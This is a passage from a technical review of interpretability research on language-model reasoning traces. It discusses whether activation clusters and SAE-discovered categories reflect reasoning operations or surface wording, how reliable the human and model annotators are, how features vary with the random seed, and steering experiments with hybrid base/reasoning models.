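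The control makes the difference look larger than a fairer comparison would. The five real solutions are close to each other, while the five control solutions can come from anywhere in the other clusters. Almost any sensible measure of similarity, including one based on words, would produce more similar groups than that. The researchers didn't ask the judges about the text clusters, so we don't know whether activations are any better than text at grouping solutions with the same approach.

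In a further experiment, Goudarzi and colleagues asked each model to solve 50 problems in different ways. They also paraphrased each problem twice without asking for a particular approach. The model wrote a new solution for every version, and the researchers clustered the signatures. In all eight models, changing the requested approach put solutions to the same problem in different clusters for at least 60% of the problems. In seven models, at least 70% of the paraphrases stayed in the same cluster as the original, but in Mistral-7B-Instruct only 48% did.

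The percentages for approach and rewording are not directly comparable, because the first counts problems and the second counts individual paraphrases. A problem counts as shifted if any of its requested approaches lands in a different cluster from the others. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, 64% of the problems shifted and 28% of the paraphrases changed cluster. Each problem has two paraphrases, so up to 56% of the problems could have had at least one that changed cluster. The effect of approach in this model may therefore not be much larger than the effect of rewording. The effect of approach is much clearer in Ministral-8B, where 94% of the problems shifted and at most 36% could have had a paraphrase that changed cluster.

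A more basic difficulty is that the paraphrases reword the problem, so the model can still write much the same solution as before. Asking for another approach changes the solution's words, symbols and length along with its method. The experiment shows that the clusters respond to what the model writes, but not which aspect of it they respond to. Because their procedure can process any text, the researchers could test this by rewriting a solution in other words, keeping its method, and running the model on the new version.

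### Length, notation and format

Length could affect the signatures through the gradient. The loss is an average over tokens, and the gradients of different tokens partly cancel out, so a long solution will usually have a smaller average gradient than a short one. Goudarzi and colleagues rescale each signature to the same overall size, but this doesn't remove the effect, because only one of the three numbers for each module depends on the gradient. Notation could matter too, if digits and operators produce larger or smaller activations than ordinary words. Solutions that eliminate variables contain a lot of algebra, and solutions that add up quantities contain a lot of short sums. Either pattern could make solutions with the same approach cluster together even if the model doesn't represent the approach itself.

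Researchers have found these influences in other activations too, and Zhang and colleagues reported a link with response length for RISE. *Shaping Schema via Language Representation as the Next Frontier for LLM Intelligence* (2026) wrote the same logical problems about circuits in 15 formats and averaged Qwen3-32B's last-layer activations over each version. The averages formed a separate cluster for each format, with a silhouette score of 0.93, and format accounted for 96.8% of the variance. This is probably an extreme case, because the last layer is the closest to the choice of words and the formats were very different, but it shows that activations can differ even when the content is identical.

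Clusters may also follow a sentence's position in the trace. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) found that activations taken just before each "Step" marker separated by step number. Restatements could therefore cluster partly because they come early, and final answers partly because they come late.

All of these are easy to measure. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) studies how much each reasoning step matters. For each step, it records the relative position, the number of tokens, numerals and arithmetic symbols, and the similarity to earlier steps and to the prompt. Researchers could cluster steps using only features like these and check how closely the results match the activation clusters.

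### Controls that separate the explanations

*Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (Jeong, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) includes many of the necessary controls, although for categories the researchers defined in advance. Its eight operations follow Pólya's phases of problem solving and include extracting information, dividing a problem into parts, recalling a fact, deducing, calculating and giving the final answer. GPT-5 labelled stretches of text in correct solutions to mathematics and theorem-based questions. For each operation, the researchers found a direction in the model's activations that separated it from the other seven, and tested that direction on new text.

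The table compares this with classifiers given only a stretch's position in the trace or only its words. The numbers are AUC scores, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Model | Position only | Words only | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.718 | 0.849 | 0.937 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.708 | 0.854 | 0.895 |
| Gemma4-31B | 0.751 | 0.802 | 0.899 |

A classifier that uses only word counts comes fairly close to one that uses activations, especially for Qwen2.5-7B. The words-only classifier ignores word order and everything outside the stretch, both of which the activations reflect. GPT-5 assigned the labels by reading the text, so a good enough reader could recover them from it. The gap between the classifiers means word counts don't fully explain the result, but a text embedding that included the preceding steps might close it.

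Jeong and colleagues also compared each stretch with one that used similar words for a different operation and one that used different words for the same operation. The typical stretch scored closer to the one with the same operation on the direction for that operation. This held for all eight operations, but the effect was not clearly above zero for recall, algebra and arithmetic, which correspond to some of the most common categories in the nine published schemes.

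The directions still worked when a stretch contained words typical of another operation, with AUCs of 0.919 for Qwen3-8B and 0.884 for Qwen2.5-7B. They also worked among stretches from similar positions in the trace, and among stretches in which 50–75% of the tokens were digits or mathematical symbols. The last test used only 49 stretches, and arithmetic had the lowest score.

In these supervised tests, the researchers look for directions that fit known labels. A clustering algorithm has to find the groups without labels, and might pick up topic instead if topic causes more variation. In an additional test, Jeong and colleagues kept only the eight directions along which the activations varied most, chosen without using the labels, and could still tell the operations apart with AUC scores of 0.846–0.908. This suggests that clustering needn't pick up topic instead, since clustering and small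 SAEs depend on such large variation. But the sample contained similar numbers of stretches for each operation and came mostly from mathematics, so topic had less chance to dominate than it does in exam questions that include law.

The results also give a reason to be careful with schemes built from early layers. In Qwen3-8B, common words such as "so" and "the" had similar representations across operations in early layers, and separated by operation only in middle and later layers. The early-layer signal was concentrated on a few tokens, but averages over a stretch of tokens could often still distinguish operations, which Jeong and colleagues attribute to combining several local cues. A scheme built from sentence averages at layer 4 could therefore look sensible because it adds up cue words.

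None of the eight operations is checking or backtracking, the two for which the dispute about cue words is most serious. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to testing cue words without reasoning, though only for one SAE feature. The paper instructed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to use expressions such as "First" and "Therefore" without doing any calculation. The feature was less active under this instruction than when the model answered directly, and much less active than when it reasoned step by step. This is evidence against the feature being a simple word detector, but the feature may have responded to the instruction not to calculate.

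Another way to rule out the wording of a solution is to look at the activations before the model has written it. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) trained a classifier to predict whether a model would solve a problem by derivation or by enumeration. In one of two models, its predictions were better than chance before the written reasoning had analysed the function in the question. Those predictions can't have depended on the wording of the solution, though they may have depended on something in the question that tends to go with one strategy.

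Nobody seems to have applied this range of controls to clusters found without labels. The published schemes would be a good place to start, because Venhoff and colleagues have released their code and results. Researchers could write sentences that check a claim about a contract or a multiplication, each with and without "Wait", and add sentences that contain "Wait" but check nothing. They could then place each sentence in a suitable trace and run it through the existing SAEs. If a check changes category when "Wait" is removed, the category follows wording. If the legal checks are grouped with other sentences about law, the category follows topic. If the checks stay together across both changes, and apart from the empty "Wait" sentences, that would be much better evidence that the category reflects an operation than a convincing category title. Researchers would also need to cluster text embeddings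 of the same sentences, with the same preceding text, to see whether the activations add anything.

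## Whether the categories are reproducible and free of human choices

Testing a category on reworded sentences makes sense only if the category stays the same from one attempt to the next. Researchers who work with activations doubt that annotated categories do, because two annotators may read the same definition differently. An SAE's categories could also change between training runs, because each run starts from random numbers. Researchers have measured both kinds of variation, but in such different ways that the figures are hard to compare.

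### Correcting agreement for chance

Two annotators can agree often simply because one category is very common. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

$P_o$ is the share of steps on which the annotators agree. $P_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and chance agreement gives 0.

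Suppose two annotators sort 100 steps into "reflection" and "other", and each puts 80 of them in "other". By chance, both would choose "other" for 64% of the steps and "reflection" for 4%, so $P_e$ is 0.68. If they actually agree on 86% of the steps, kappa is 0.18 / 0.32, or about 0.56. Kappa is much lower than 86% because it discounts the agreement expected by chance, most of which is on "other". Of the 27 steps that at least one annotator labels "reflection", both give that label to only 13.

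Real figures can look much like this. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), which evaluates AI agents on reasoning tasks, two people labelling the agents' errors agreed on 86.8% of their decisions, but kappa was only 0.47. Kappa can also be misleadingly low when almost every label is the same. *AVCORP* (2026), a paper about resisting deception, describes an annotator who passed all 200 reasoning traces and a model that passed 199, so they agreed on 99.5%, but kappa was 0.

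### Agreement between annotator models

For RISE, Zhang and colleagues compared labels from GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a keyword list, and every pair agreed on over 85% of steps. GPT-5 and GPT-4o agreed on about 94%. These are raw agreement figures, and the paper doesn't report kappa. If 80% of the steps were neither reflection nor backtracking, and the rest were evenly split between the two, 85% agreement would mean a kappa of about 0.56 and 94% about 0.82. The prompt also told the models to answer "others" when unsure, which makes agreement on that label more likely.

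High agreement with a keyword list isn't fully reassuring either. If a list that includes "Wait", "verify" and "seems right" reproduces more than 85% of GPT-5's labels, GPT-5 may be relying on much the same words.

In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) used nine labels, such as "compute", "check" and "backtrack", to study what a model learns from logic puzzles. They refined the labels and the prompts until two DeepSeek models agreed on 86% of a separate set of text spans. The worked example had the same percentage, but less of the agreement here would be expected by chance because the labels are spread more evenly. If the two models used the labels in the proportions that the final classifier found in mathematics traces, kappa would be about 0.83.

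Even so, the two annotator models come from the same developer and may share mistakes. Kappa would also hardly change if they disagreed about every case of backtracking, because backtracking makes up only 0.9% of the labels in those mathematics traces. Yet one of the paper's main findings is that ordinary reinforcement learning cut backtracking by 80%, from 0.41 to 0.08 cases per trace.

### Agreement with people

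Several hand-made schemes have been compared with human labels. Li, Fan and colleagues hand-labelled 7,067 sentences from traces on nine problems and chose GPT-5 as their annotator because it matched those labels best. Jeong and colleagues had three people label each of 84 stretches of text. For *MR-Align* (2025), a method for making reasoning models more factual, two people gave each of 775 steps one or two of 15 labels. *TRACES*, by Belkhiter and colleagues, is also in the table and compares annotator models with each other on 1,000 steps.

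| Scheme | Labels | Who was compared | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Fan and colleagues | 8 | GPT-5 and people | 86.3% | 0.83 |
| Li, Zhang and colleagues | 7 | GPT-4.1 and people | 80.5% | 0.76 |
| Jeong and colleagues | 8 | three people per stretch | – | 0.67 |
| Jeong and colleagues | 8 | GPT-5 and the human majority | 76.2% | 0.72 |
| *MR-Align* | 15 | two people, exact match | 51.3% | 0.51 |
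| *TRACES* | 13 | GPT-4o-mini and itself | – | 0.78 |
| *TRACES* | 13 | GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o | – | 0.60 |
| *TRACES* | 13 | GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B | – | 0.46 |
| *TRACES* | 13 | GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral-8x22B | – | 0.39 |

(Where there are more than two sets of labels, the figure is Fleiss' kappa, a version for several annotators.)

With a detailed guidebook and a strong model, annotation can be fairly reliable. GPT-5 disagreed with the human labels of Li, Fan and colleagues on about one sentence in seven. But in TRACES, four models used the same 13 categories and their labels differed so much that the amount of "verification" in a trace could depend heavily on which model labels it. Belkhiter and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o-mini is a reliable annotator because it is consistent with itself and agrees reasonably well with GPT-4o. However, self-consistency doesn't show that labels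 are correct, since even a crude keyword rule is perfectly consistent with itself, and two models from the same company might well make similar errors.

Much of the disagreement in MR-Align seems to be about whether a step also serves a second function. Agreement rose to 83% and kappa to 0.83 when two people counted as agreeing if one person's labels included all of the other's. Schemes that allow only one label per step force annotators to choose in such cases, and two careful people can easily choose differently.

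The figures for Li, Zhang and colleagues come from 30% of their data. On the full data, GPT-4.1 with the same instructions agreed with people on only 68.1% of sentences. Their results also show that an overall kappa can overstate agreement on a single category. Of the sentences that GPT-4.1 labelled as verification in the 30% sample, people gave about 35% a different label. Kappa for whether a sentence is verification works out at about 0.69.

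Lee and colleagues found an alpha of 0.885 for ReasoningFlow, which is higher than any kappa in the table. However, one author had already divided the traces into steps, so the annotators could disagree only about labels. They disagreed, for example, about a sentence that begins "Given that Z is the midpoint, we can use the midpoint formula", which one annotator labelled as reasoning and another as planning.

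Agreement is often worse for behaviours that are hard to delimit:

- In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026), human and model labels for 60 traces agreed fairly well on whether a trace contained backtracking (kappa 0.71) but poorly on how often. It isn't obvious whether four suggested approaches in a row are four backtracks, one or none.
- For *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), human and model annotations agreed on whether a trace contained verification in 89% of 99 traces, which is a kappa of 0.65. On whether the verification was strong or weak, kappa was 0.58.
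- *BiasTrace* (2026), a study of biased reasoning, dropped two labels, "Missing Logic" and "Unresolved", because kappa between the annotator model and people was below 0.3.
- In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026), a person found planning in 11 of 56 steps and GPT-OSS-120B found it in 22, with a kappa of 0.22. For reasoning, kappa was 0.14.

The sample in the last study is tiny, and agents' steps differ from mathematical reasoning. Still, these results give some support to Zhang and colleagues' claim that reasoning behaviours are difficult to annotate. The results also matter for RISE itself, because it measures the effect of its vectors by counting reflection and backtracking steps.

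### Different seeds, different features

A trained SAE is more consistent than an annotator because it always gives the same activation the same category. But the features it learns in training can depend on the random seed, a number that fixes the SAE's starting values.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same model and the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. SAE features have no natural order, so they matched the features of two SAEs one-to-one to maximize average cosine similarity, once using the encoder vectors and once using the decoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

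By this definition, two SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features each, shared only 30% of them. Two SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, had about 33,000 features each and shared 42%. Even among nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Many of the unshared features had clear descriptions that predicted well where they would be active, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A category found in a model's activations can therefore be easy to interpret and still not appear when the seed changes, so a sensible name is poor evidence that another run would find the same category.

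Paulo and Belrose attribute the variation to the training problem, which has many different solutions that no small adjustment can improve. They conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up the activations, but not a list of the features the model really uses.

### No standard set of units

The features an SAE finds depend on the size of its dictionary as well as on the seed. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether SAEs find "canonical" features, meaning a set that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. The test moved features from larger SAEs into smaller ones. A feature that improved the smaller SAE's reconstruction carried information the smaller SAE had missed, while a feature that made it worse repeated information the smaller SAE already represented in another form. Both kinds of feature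 appeared, and the first kind showed that the smaller SAEs were incomplete.

The larger SAEs didn't find basic units either. Leask and colleagues trained another SAE on the decoder vectors of an existing one, and it broke many features into parts. A feature for Einstein, for example, split into features for scientists, Germany and famous people.

They illustrate the cause with coloured shapes. A small SAE can represent three colours and three shapes with six features, using two at a time. A larger one can learn all nine combinations, such as "blue square", and use only one at a time. Training rewards SAEs for using few features at a time, so it favours the combinations when the SAE is large enough to learn them.

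Something similar could happen with reasoning. Suppose a model states or checks a claim about law, physics or arithmetic. One SAE might learn two features for the operations and three for the subjects. Another might learn six combinations, such as "checking a legal claim". Both would reconstruct the activations well, but only the first has a category for checking in general. Even the first SAE could label a sentence by its subject rather than its operation if researchers keep only the highest-scoring feature, as Venhoff and colleagues do when they need a single label.

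Leask and colleagues call the choice of dictionary size subjective and recommend trying several sizes to see which suits the task. Their advice is reasonable for building a useful scheme but harder to accept when trying to find out how many reasoning mechanisms a model has.

### What a 93.3% match can show

To test whether the random seed affected their method's categories, Venhoff and colleagues trained an SAE with 15 categories on layer 16 of ORZ-7B five times, with a different seed each time, and compared every pair of runs. On average, 93.3% of the categories had a match with a cosine above 0.7, and the mean cosine of the matched pairs was 0.886. In the worst pair of runs, 12 of the 15 categories matched, and in three pairs all 15 did.

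This is far above the 30% for large SAEs. We should expect some improvement, because Paulo and Belrose found that the seed matters less when the dictionary is smaller and fewer features are active at once. They also found that Top-K SAEs, the type Venhoff and colleagues use, depend on the seed more than SAEs with an L1 penalty. But with 15 entries and three active at a time, it's quite plausible that most runs produce similar categories.

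A cosine of 0.7 between categories from separate runs may show very little, because even different categories in the same small SAE had cosines near 1. In an ordinary large SAE, 0.7 would be a high threshold, since two unrelated features usually have a cosine near 0.

A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose each decoder vector has a part of length $c$ that is the same for every category, and a part of length 1 that is its own and at right angles to everything else. Two categories with nothing in common except the first part then have a cosine of

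$$\frac{c^2}{c^2 + 1}$$

This cosine exceeds 0.7 once $c$ is greater than about 1.5, and it is 0.95 when $c = 4.4$. If two runs learned the same common part and completely different categories, every pair would still count as a match.

The results don't fit this extreme case. A few categories failed to match, and none should have if all the vectors were nearly identical within and across runs. The categories of the SAE in this test may be more distinct than those of most other SAEs, or the common part may vary with the seed. It is hard to tell because the paper doesn't report the cosines between different categories for this SAE.

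The test lacks a baseline measure of how similar each category is to the ones it was not matched with. An average similarity of 0.886 between matched categories would be clear evidence that the categories are stable if unmatched ones averaged 0.2, but almost no evidence if they averaged 0.85. Researchers could also subtract the average decoder vector from each run before matching, so that only the differences between categories count.

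Comparing the labels would be better still. Researchers could run the same sentences through two of the SAEs, pair up the categories and calculate kappa. This would test whether a sentence lands in the same category each time, which is what users of a scheme care about. It would also measure the reliability of discovery and annotation on the same scale for the first time.

Even a convincing result would cover only one SAE, and not the one behind the published scheme for ORZ-7B, which comes from layer 20 and has 10 categories. A category can also be stable without being a reasoning operation. For example, sentences about law differ from the rest in so many ways that they would probably form a group with almost any seed.

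### Choices that remain in discovery

Changing the seed does not change any of the human decisions. Venhoff and colleagues argue that their method avoids "pre-existing assumptions about how models reason", but they also write that their settings reflect their hypotheses about reasoning. For example, the dictionary size represents the number of mechanisms they expect a model to use.

The researchers also chose the exam questions, the division into sentences, the averaging over tokens, and the layers and dictionary sizes to try. Using Countdown games instead of exam questions would presumably have produced different categories, and splitting the traces into paragraphs instead of sentences might have too.

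Naming the clusters involves more choices. Venhoff and colleagues say that using o4-mini to name them doesn't reintroduce assumptions, because the SAE has already formed the groups. But in an appendix, they say they used a stronger model for this step because the titles and descriptions "fundamentally determine the semantic boundaries of each category". Both can be true, because the SAE forms the groups but o4-mini writes the definitions other researchers would apply.

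The graders then affect which SAE is selected. The prompt for the consistency score tells GPT-4.1-mini to ignore a sentence's topic and consider its function in the reasoning. This is sensible if the aim is a scheme of reasoning functions. But it means that Venhoff and colleagues selected the layer and the number of categories partly because the resulting descriptions worked well as functions, so the categories in the published schemes look like functions to some extent because of this selection.

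These choices don't make the results arbitrary, because the researcher who makes them still can't decide which sentences end up together, as someone writing definitions can. The choices may also have little effect. To find out, researchers would have to vary them one at a time and measure how many sentences change category.

### What a person called the clusters

Venhoff and colleagues also checked their model judges against 400 human annotations. For the three judges that score the schemes, agreement with people was between 0.45 and 0.52, measured by kappa for yes-or-no decisions and by the correlation $r$ for ratings. On "well-defined" categories, agreement rose to a kappa of 0.80 and an $r$ of 0.92. They don't explain how they chose those categories. If they chose them based on where the judges and people agreed, the higher figures would be almost guaranteed.

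The judges that helped to choose among 60 SAEs per model agree with people only moderately, about as well as GPT-4o-mini agrees with Llama-3.3-70B in TRACES. This also limits how well the discovered schemes work outside the model they came from, because someone then has to apply their descriptions to text, which has the same reliability problems as other annotation.

To test o4-mini's labels, one person read the sentences from each of 15 ORZ-7B clusters without seeing the labels, and wrote a title and description for each cluster. Eight of the 15 matched o4-mini's label exactly, six matched partly and one didn't match. Venhoff and colleagues count the partial matches as agreement and report 14 out of 15 as strong validation.

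In the partial matches, the person tended to name the content of the sentences, while o4-mini tended to name a mechanism. For example, the person wrote "Calculate physical properties" where o4-mini wrote "Applying Known Formulas". In the one clear disagreement, the person wrote "Logical & Combinatorial Statements" and o4-mini wrote "Stating Intermediate Results".

Venhoff and colleagues think that o4-mini identified the higher-level function and the person noticed only the subject matter. This is possible, since a sentence that calculates a density does apply a formula, and people without training in a scheme may notice the subject first. But the person may instead have described what the sentences had in common. The prompt for o4-mini presupposed a shared role, so the model would have named one even if the sentences had only physics in common.

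The SAE could help to decide between the two names. A sentence that calculates compound interest should fall into the category if it is about applying formulas, but not if it is about physical properties. In the latter case, a sentence that estimates a density without any formula should fall into it. Running a few hundred such sentences through the SAE would take little effort and be more informative than asking a second person for names.

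## What steering experiments show about the categories

Defenders of discovered categories cite steering experiments as evidence that the categories do more than follow wording or topic. When researchers add a category's direction to a model's activations, the model writes something different and may even reach a different answer. Defenders argue that a category that merely described the text couldn't have this effect.

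Steering works with categories from every source, so its success alone can't show that one source is better than another. Zhang and colleagues changed the amount of reflection with SAE features, Lippl and colleagues changed a model's routes with vectors from k-means clusters, and Venhoff and colleagues changed the amount of backtracking with vectors based on GPT-4o's labels. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff and colleagues built a hybrid model to find out what reasoning training adds to a base model, the ordinary model that a reasoning model comes from. They think the base model can already carry out each kind of step, and that reasoning training mostly teaches it when to do so.

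### How the hybrid model works

The base model and the reasoning model both process the same unfinished solution. For each new token:

1. The base model proposes a token.
2. If the reasoning model agrees, the token stands. If it disagrees, the hybrid model intervenes.
3. The SAE scores the reasoning model's activation at that position, and the highest score determines the category.
4. The hybrid model adds that category's vector to the base model's activations, and the base model chooses the token again.

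Suppose the base model has written "17 times 6 is 102" and is about to state the answer, while the reasoning model would start a check. The SAE might select the category "Verifying Intermediate Results", and that category's vector might lead the base model to write "Dividing". If the base model then finishes the check without help, Venhoff and colleagues can say that it could already check its work and only needed the signal to do so.

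The vectors are not the SAE's own decoder vectors. Venhoff and colleagues train them separately, on text that the reasoning model wrote. In a 2025 version of the paper, they took the 8,192 sentences with the highest SAE scores in each category and kept the 2,048 that the base model found hardest to predict. They then adjusted a vector $v_c$ to make the base model more likely to write those sentences:

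$$\mathcal{L}(v_c) = -\sum_i \log P_{\text{base}}\big(t_i \mid C,\, t_{<i};\; v_c + v_{\text{bias}}\big)$$

Here $t_i$ are the tokens of a sentence, $C$ is the text before it, and $P_{\text{base}}$ is the base model's probability when both vectors are added to its activations 37% of the way through its layers. The bias vector $v_{\text{bias}}$ is the same for every category. Venhoff and colleagues trained it first, on randomly chosen traces, so that it would capture what all traces have in common, such as writing in the first person.

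### What the hybrid model recovered

Venhoff and colleagues measure success by how much of the accuracy gap between the two models the hybrid model closes:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{A_{\text{hybrid}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{reasoning}} - A_{\text{base}}}$$

In the 2026 paper, the hybrid model recovered about 76% of the gap for models trained by reinforcement learning but only 11% for distilled ones. The 2025 version covered fewer models and reported recovering "up to 91%". The table shows the 2025 version's results on MATH500, and the last column gives the average share of a solution's tokens that were steered.

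| Reasoning model | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning | Gap recovered | Steered tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 66.2% | 68.4% | 78.6% | 18% | 10.7% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 27.8% | 29.6% | 79.8% | 4% | 15.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 58.6% | 75.4% | 86.4% | 60% | 7.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 59.4% | 74.6% | 86.0% | 57% | 9.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 63.4% | 84.4% | 86.4% | 91% | 12.0% |

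The 91% comes from QwQ-32B, the only one of the five that DeepSeek hadn't distilled from R1. The percentages can also make small gains look large. On the school problems of GSM8K, the hybrid model for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B recovered 82% of a gap of only 2.2 points. The smallest distilled model did worse on GSM8K than its base model, so there was no gap to recover. The last two rows of the table have the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B, with the same prompt, but its accuracy differs by four points, so differences of a few points may be noise.

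The claim narrowed between the two versions. In 2025, Venhoff and colleagues suggested that distillation, too, may mainly teach a smaller model when to use strategies it already has. A recovery of 11% gives that idea little support. The method changed, so the percentages in the two versions aren't directly comparable, but the 2026 results fit the paper's title much better for models trained by reinforcement learning than for distilled ones.

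### Random categories and random vectors

If each vector does what its category's name suggests, the hybrid model should do much worse with the wrong vectors. In the 2026 paper, it recovered 20–28% of the gap when it picked categories at random, far below 76%, so the choice of vector at each step matters. But some of the gap closes even when the category has nothing to do with the step.

The 2025 version has three ablations, or tests that remove or randomise one part of the method. All three used QwQ-32B and MATH500.

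| Steering | Accuracy | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 63.4% | 0% |
| Bias vector only | 76.8% | 58% |
| Bias vector and random vectors | 77.2% | 60% |
| Bias vector and randomly chosen categories | 77.8% | 63% |
| Full hybrid model | 84.4% | 91% |

Almost two-thirds of the improvement came from the bias vector, which doesn't depend on the categories. Adding the right category vectors at the right moments raised accuracy by a further 7.6 points, while the random versions added at most one point. So the categories contributed, but much less than the 91% suggests.

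Venhoff and colleagues had o4-mini compare 500 solutions from the base model with 500 from the base model plus the bias vector. The base model tended to write a bare list of numbered steps. With the bias vector, it restated the problem, explained its reasons, recalled relevant theorems and verified intermediate results. Venhoff and colleagues describe this as a change in style and structure, not as specific reasoning mechanisms. Yet restating, recalling and verifying are categories in their schemes. It's hard to see why these behaviors should count as mechanisms when a category vector produces them if they count as style when the bias vector does.

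No ablation in either version replaces the discovered scheme with a different one. Suppose someone sorted the training sentences by their first word, such as "So", "Wait" or "Let", and trained a vector for each group. Each vector would promote a different way of starting a sentence. Applying the right vector at the right moment would probably bring the base model's text closer to the reasoning model's, and applying a random one would help less. The random-category test would then give a similar result for a scheme based entirely on wording. Random groups of sentences would be an even simpler control, since their vectors would also be trained to predict the reasoning model's text.

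So the hybrid model doesn't show that discovered categories are better than hand-written or arbitrary ones. Venhoff and colleagues didn't need to show this, because they expected other schemes to work about as well for their purpose.

### A few categories do most of the steering

The scheme for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B has five categories, but two of them account for nearly all the steered tokens. On MATH500, the 2025 version used "Problem Restatement" for 60.7% of the steered tokens and "Metacognitive Markers", the category of phrases like "Hmm", for 35.5%. On GSM8K, the two together made up 97.4%. "Numeric Computation" made up less than 4% on either benchmark.

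Even so, this hybrid model's accuracy on MATH500 was 16.8 points higher than the base model's. A model probably doesn't get this much better at competition mathematics just by restating the problem and writing "Hmm". The bias vector may have caused much of the gain, as it did for QwQ-32B. The two category vectors are named after sentences in the training data, but they may also do something more general. A vector that makes those sentences more likely could have quite different effects in the middle of a calculation.

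Other pairs of models used a wider range of categories. For QwQ-32B on MATH500, stating known equations, presenting conclusions, numerical computation and planning next steps each accounted for 20–24% of the steered tokens. For R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, "Evaluating Expressions" made up 43.0%, followed by announcing a computation and drawing conclusions. Solvers seem to need these steps, but ordinary models also take them all the time. Checking, the behaviour people most associate with reasoning models, isn't among the leading categories for either model. The accuracy gains therefore provide little evidence about whether the checking category contains real checks.

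### How much the reasoning model contributes

The reasoning model runs throughout the experiment. Its predictions determine when to intervene, and its activations determine the category. In the 2025 version, it also directly influenced the choice of token, because the hybrid model tried several steering strengths at each position and kept the token to which the reasoning model gave the highest probability. For the three smaller pairs, the hybrid model tried ten strengths with each of five ranges of earlier tokens to steer, or 50 combinations.

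When the search covered fewer combinations, recovery for the 14-billion-parameter pair on MATH500 fell from 60% to 39%, and the hybrid model based on Llama-3.1-8B scored 22.4%, below the base model's 27.8%.

Fifteen vectors can't themselves contain enough information to dictate the right tokens across hundreds of different problems, as Venhoff and colleagues argue, but choosing among them can add a lot. The 32-billion-parameter models have 15 categories and six strengths, so each steered position has 90 options and can convey up to 6.5 bits. The hybrid model for QwQ-32B steered about 98 tokens per problem on MATH500, which allows more than 600 bits in total, while a whole-number answer below 1,000 takes only ten. The real amount must be much smaller than 600 bits, because many options lead to the same token, but the reasoning model could still guide the solution through these choices.

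*Sparse but Critical* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, shows how much such guidance can achieve in a simpler experiment without categories or vectors. The base model, again Qwen2.5-32B, wrote solutions to problems from AIME 2024. Wherever its predictions differed by more than a threshold from those of a model trained by reinforcement learning, the trained model supplied the next token instead. The two rows show results for two versions of the trained model, which used different reinforcement learning methods.

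| Trained model | Base accuracy | With replaced tokens | Trained model's accuracy | Tokens replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL | 8.2% | over 25% | 25.5% | 3.9% |
| DAPO | 8.2% | over 44% | 44.8% | 7.8% |

Replacing a small share of tokens closed almost the whole gap. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) also reports that a few replacements are enough to reach the trained model's accuracy, under several different rules for choosing them. The hybrid model has a stricter requirement, because the base model has to produce the token itself after receiving one of a few fixed vectors. This may not be very hard, though. At positions where the predictions clearly differed, the Qwen team found that the trained model's top-ranked token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time, so fairly crude steering could be enough to move it to first place.

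The Qwen team also did the reverse, inserting the base model's tokens into the trained model's solutions. Replacing about 5% of the tokens, or 29 per solution, reduced the SimpleRL model's accuracy to the base model's level. Most of the inserted tokens looked reasonable, and some seemed interchangeable with the originals. Accuracy can therefore change a great deal without any visible change in the kind of reasoning step, so a gain in accuracy doesn't by itself show that steering activated a particular reasoning operation.

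These results suggest a different explanation for the contrast between 76% and 11%. Reinforcement learning left the model's predictions almost unchanged at 83–98% of positions. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given text as distillation does, changed them at many more. If distilled models differ from their base models at more positions, occasional steering will recover less of the gap, whether or not the base model can already carry out each step.

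### Comparisons with other ways of steering

A fair test of the categories would keep the hybrid model the same and change only the category scheme. Nobody seems to have published such a test. The closest comparison is in *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026), where Fang, Wang and colleagues tried to make two 8-billion-parameter reasoning models use one of five strategies: understanding the problem, planning, backtracking, verifying by another method, and reasoning from a hypothesis.

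They compared four methods. The first raised the probability of keywords for the strategy, and the second inserted a written instruction into the trace. The third added a vector based on a language model's labels, as in the 2025 experiment by Venhoff and colleagues, and the fourth added a feature from an SAE with 65,536 entries. Three language models then judged whether the steered text showed the strategy more explicitly than the unsteered text. The table gives the average share of cases in which at least two of the three judged it more explicit.

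| Method | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Raising the probability of keywords | 41% | 49% |
| Inserting an instruction | 43% | 51% |
| Vector from a language model's labels | 62% | 72% |
| SAE feature | 76% | 87% |

The SAE features did best, which suggests that an SAE can provide cleaner directions than averages over labelled text. But part of the advantage may come from how Fang and colleagues selected the features. They kept features that promoted the strategy's keywords, then tested them on 50 responses and used the one that worked best. The labelled vectors apparently had no similar selection step.

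All four methods used the same five strategies, which people wrote. So the experiment compares ways of finding a direction for a known category, and it can't show whether an SAE finds better categories.

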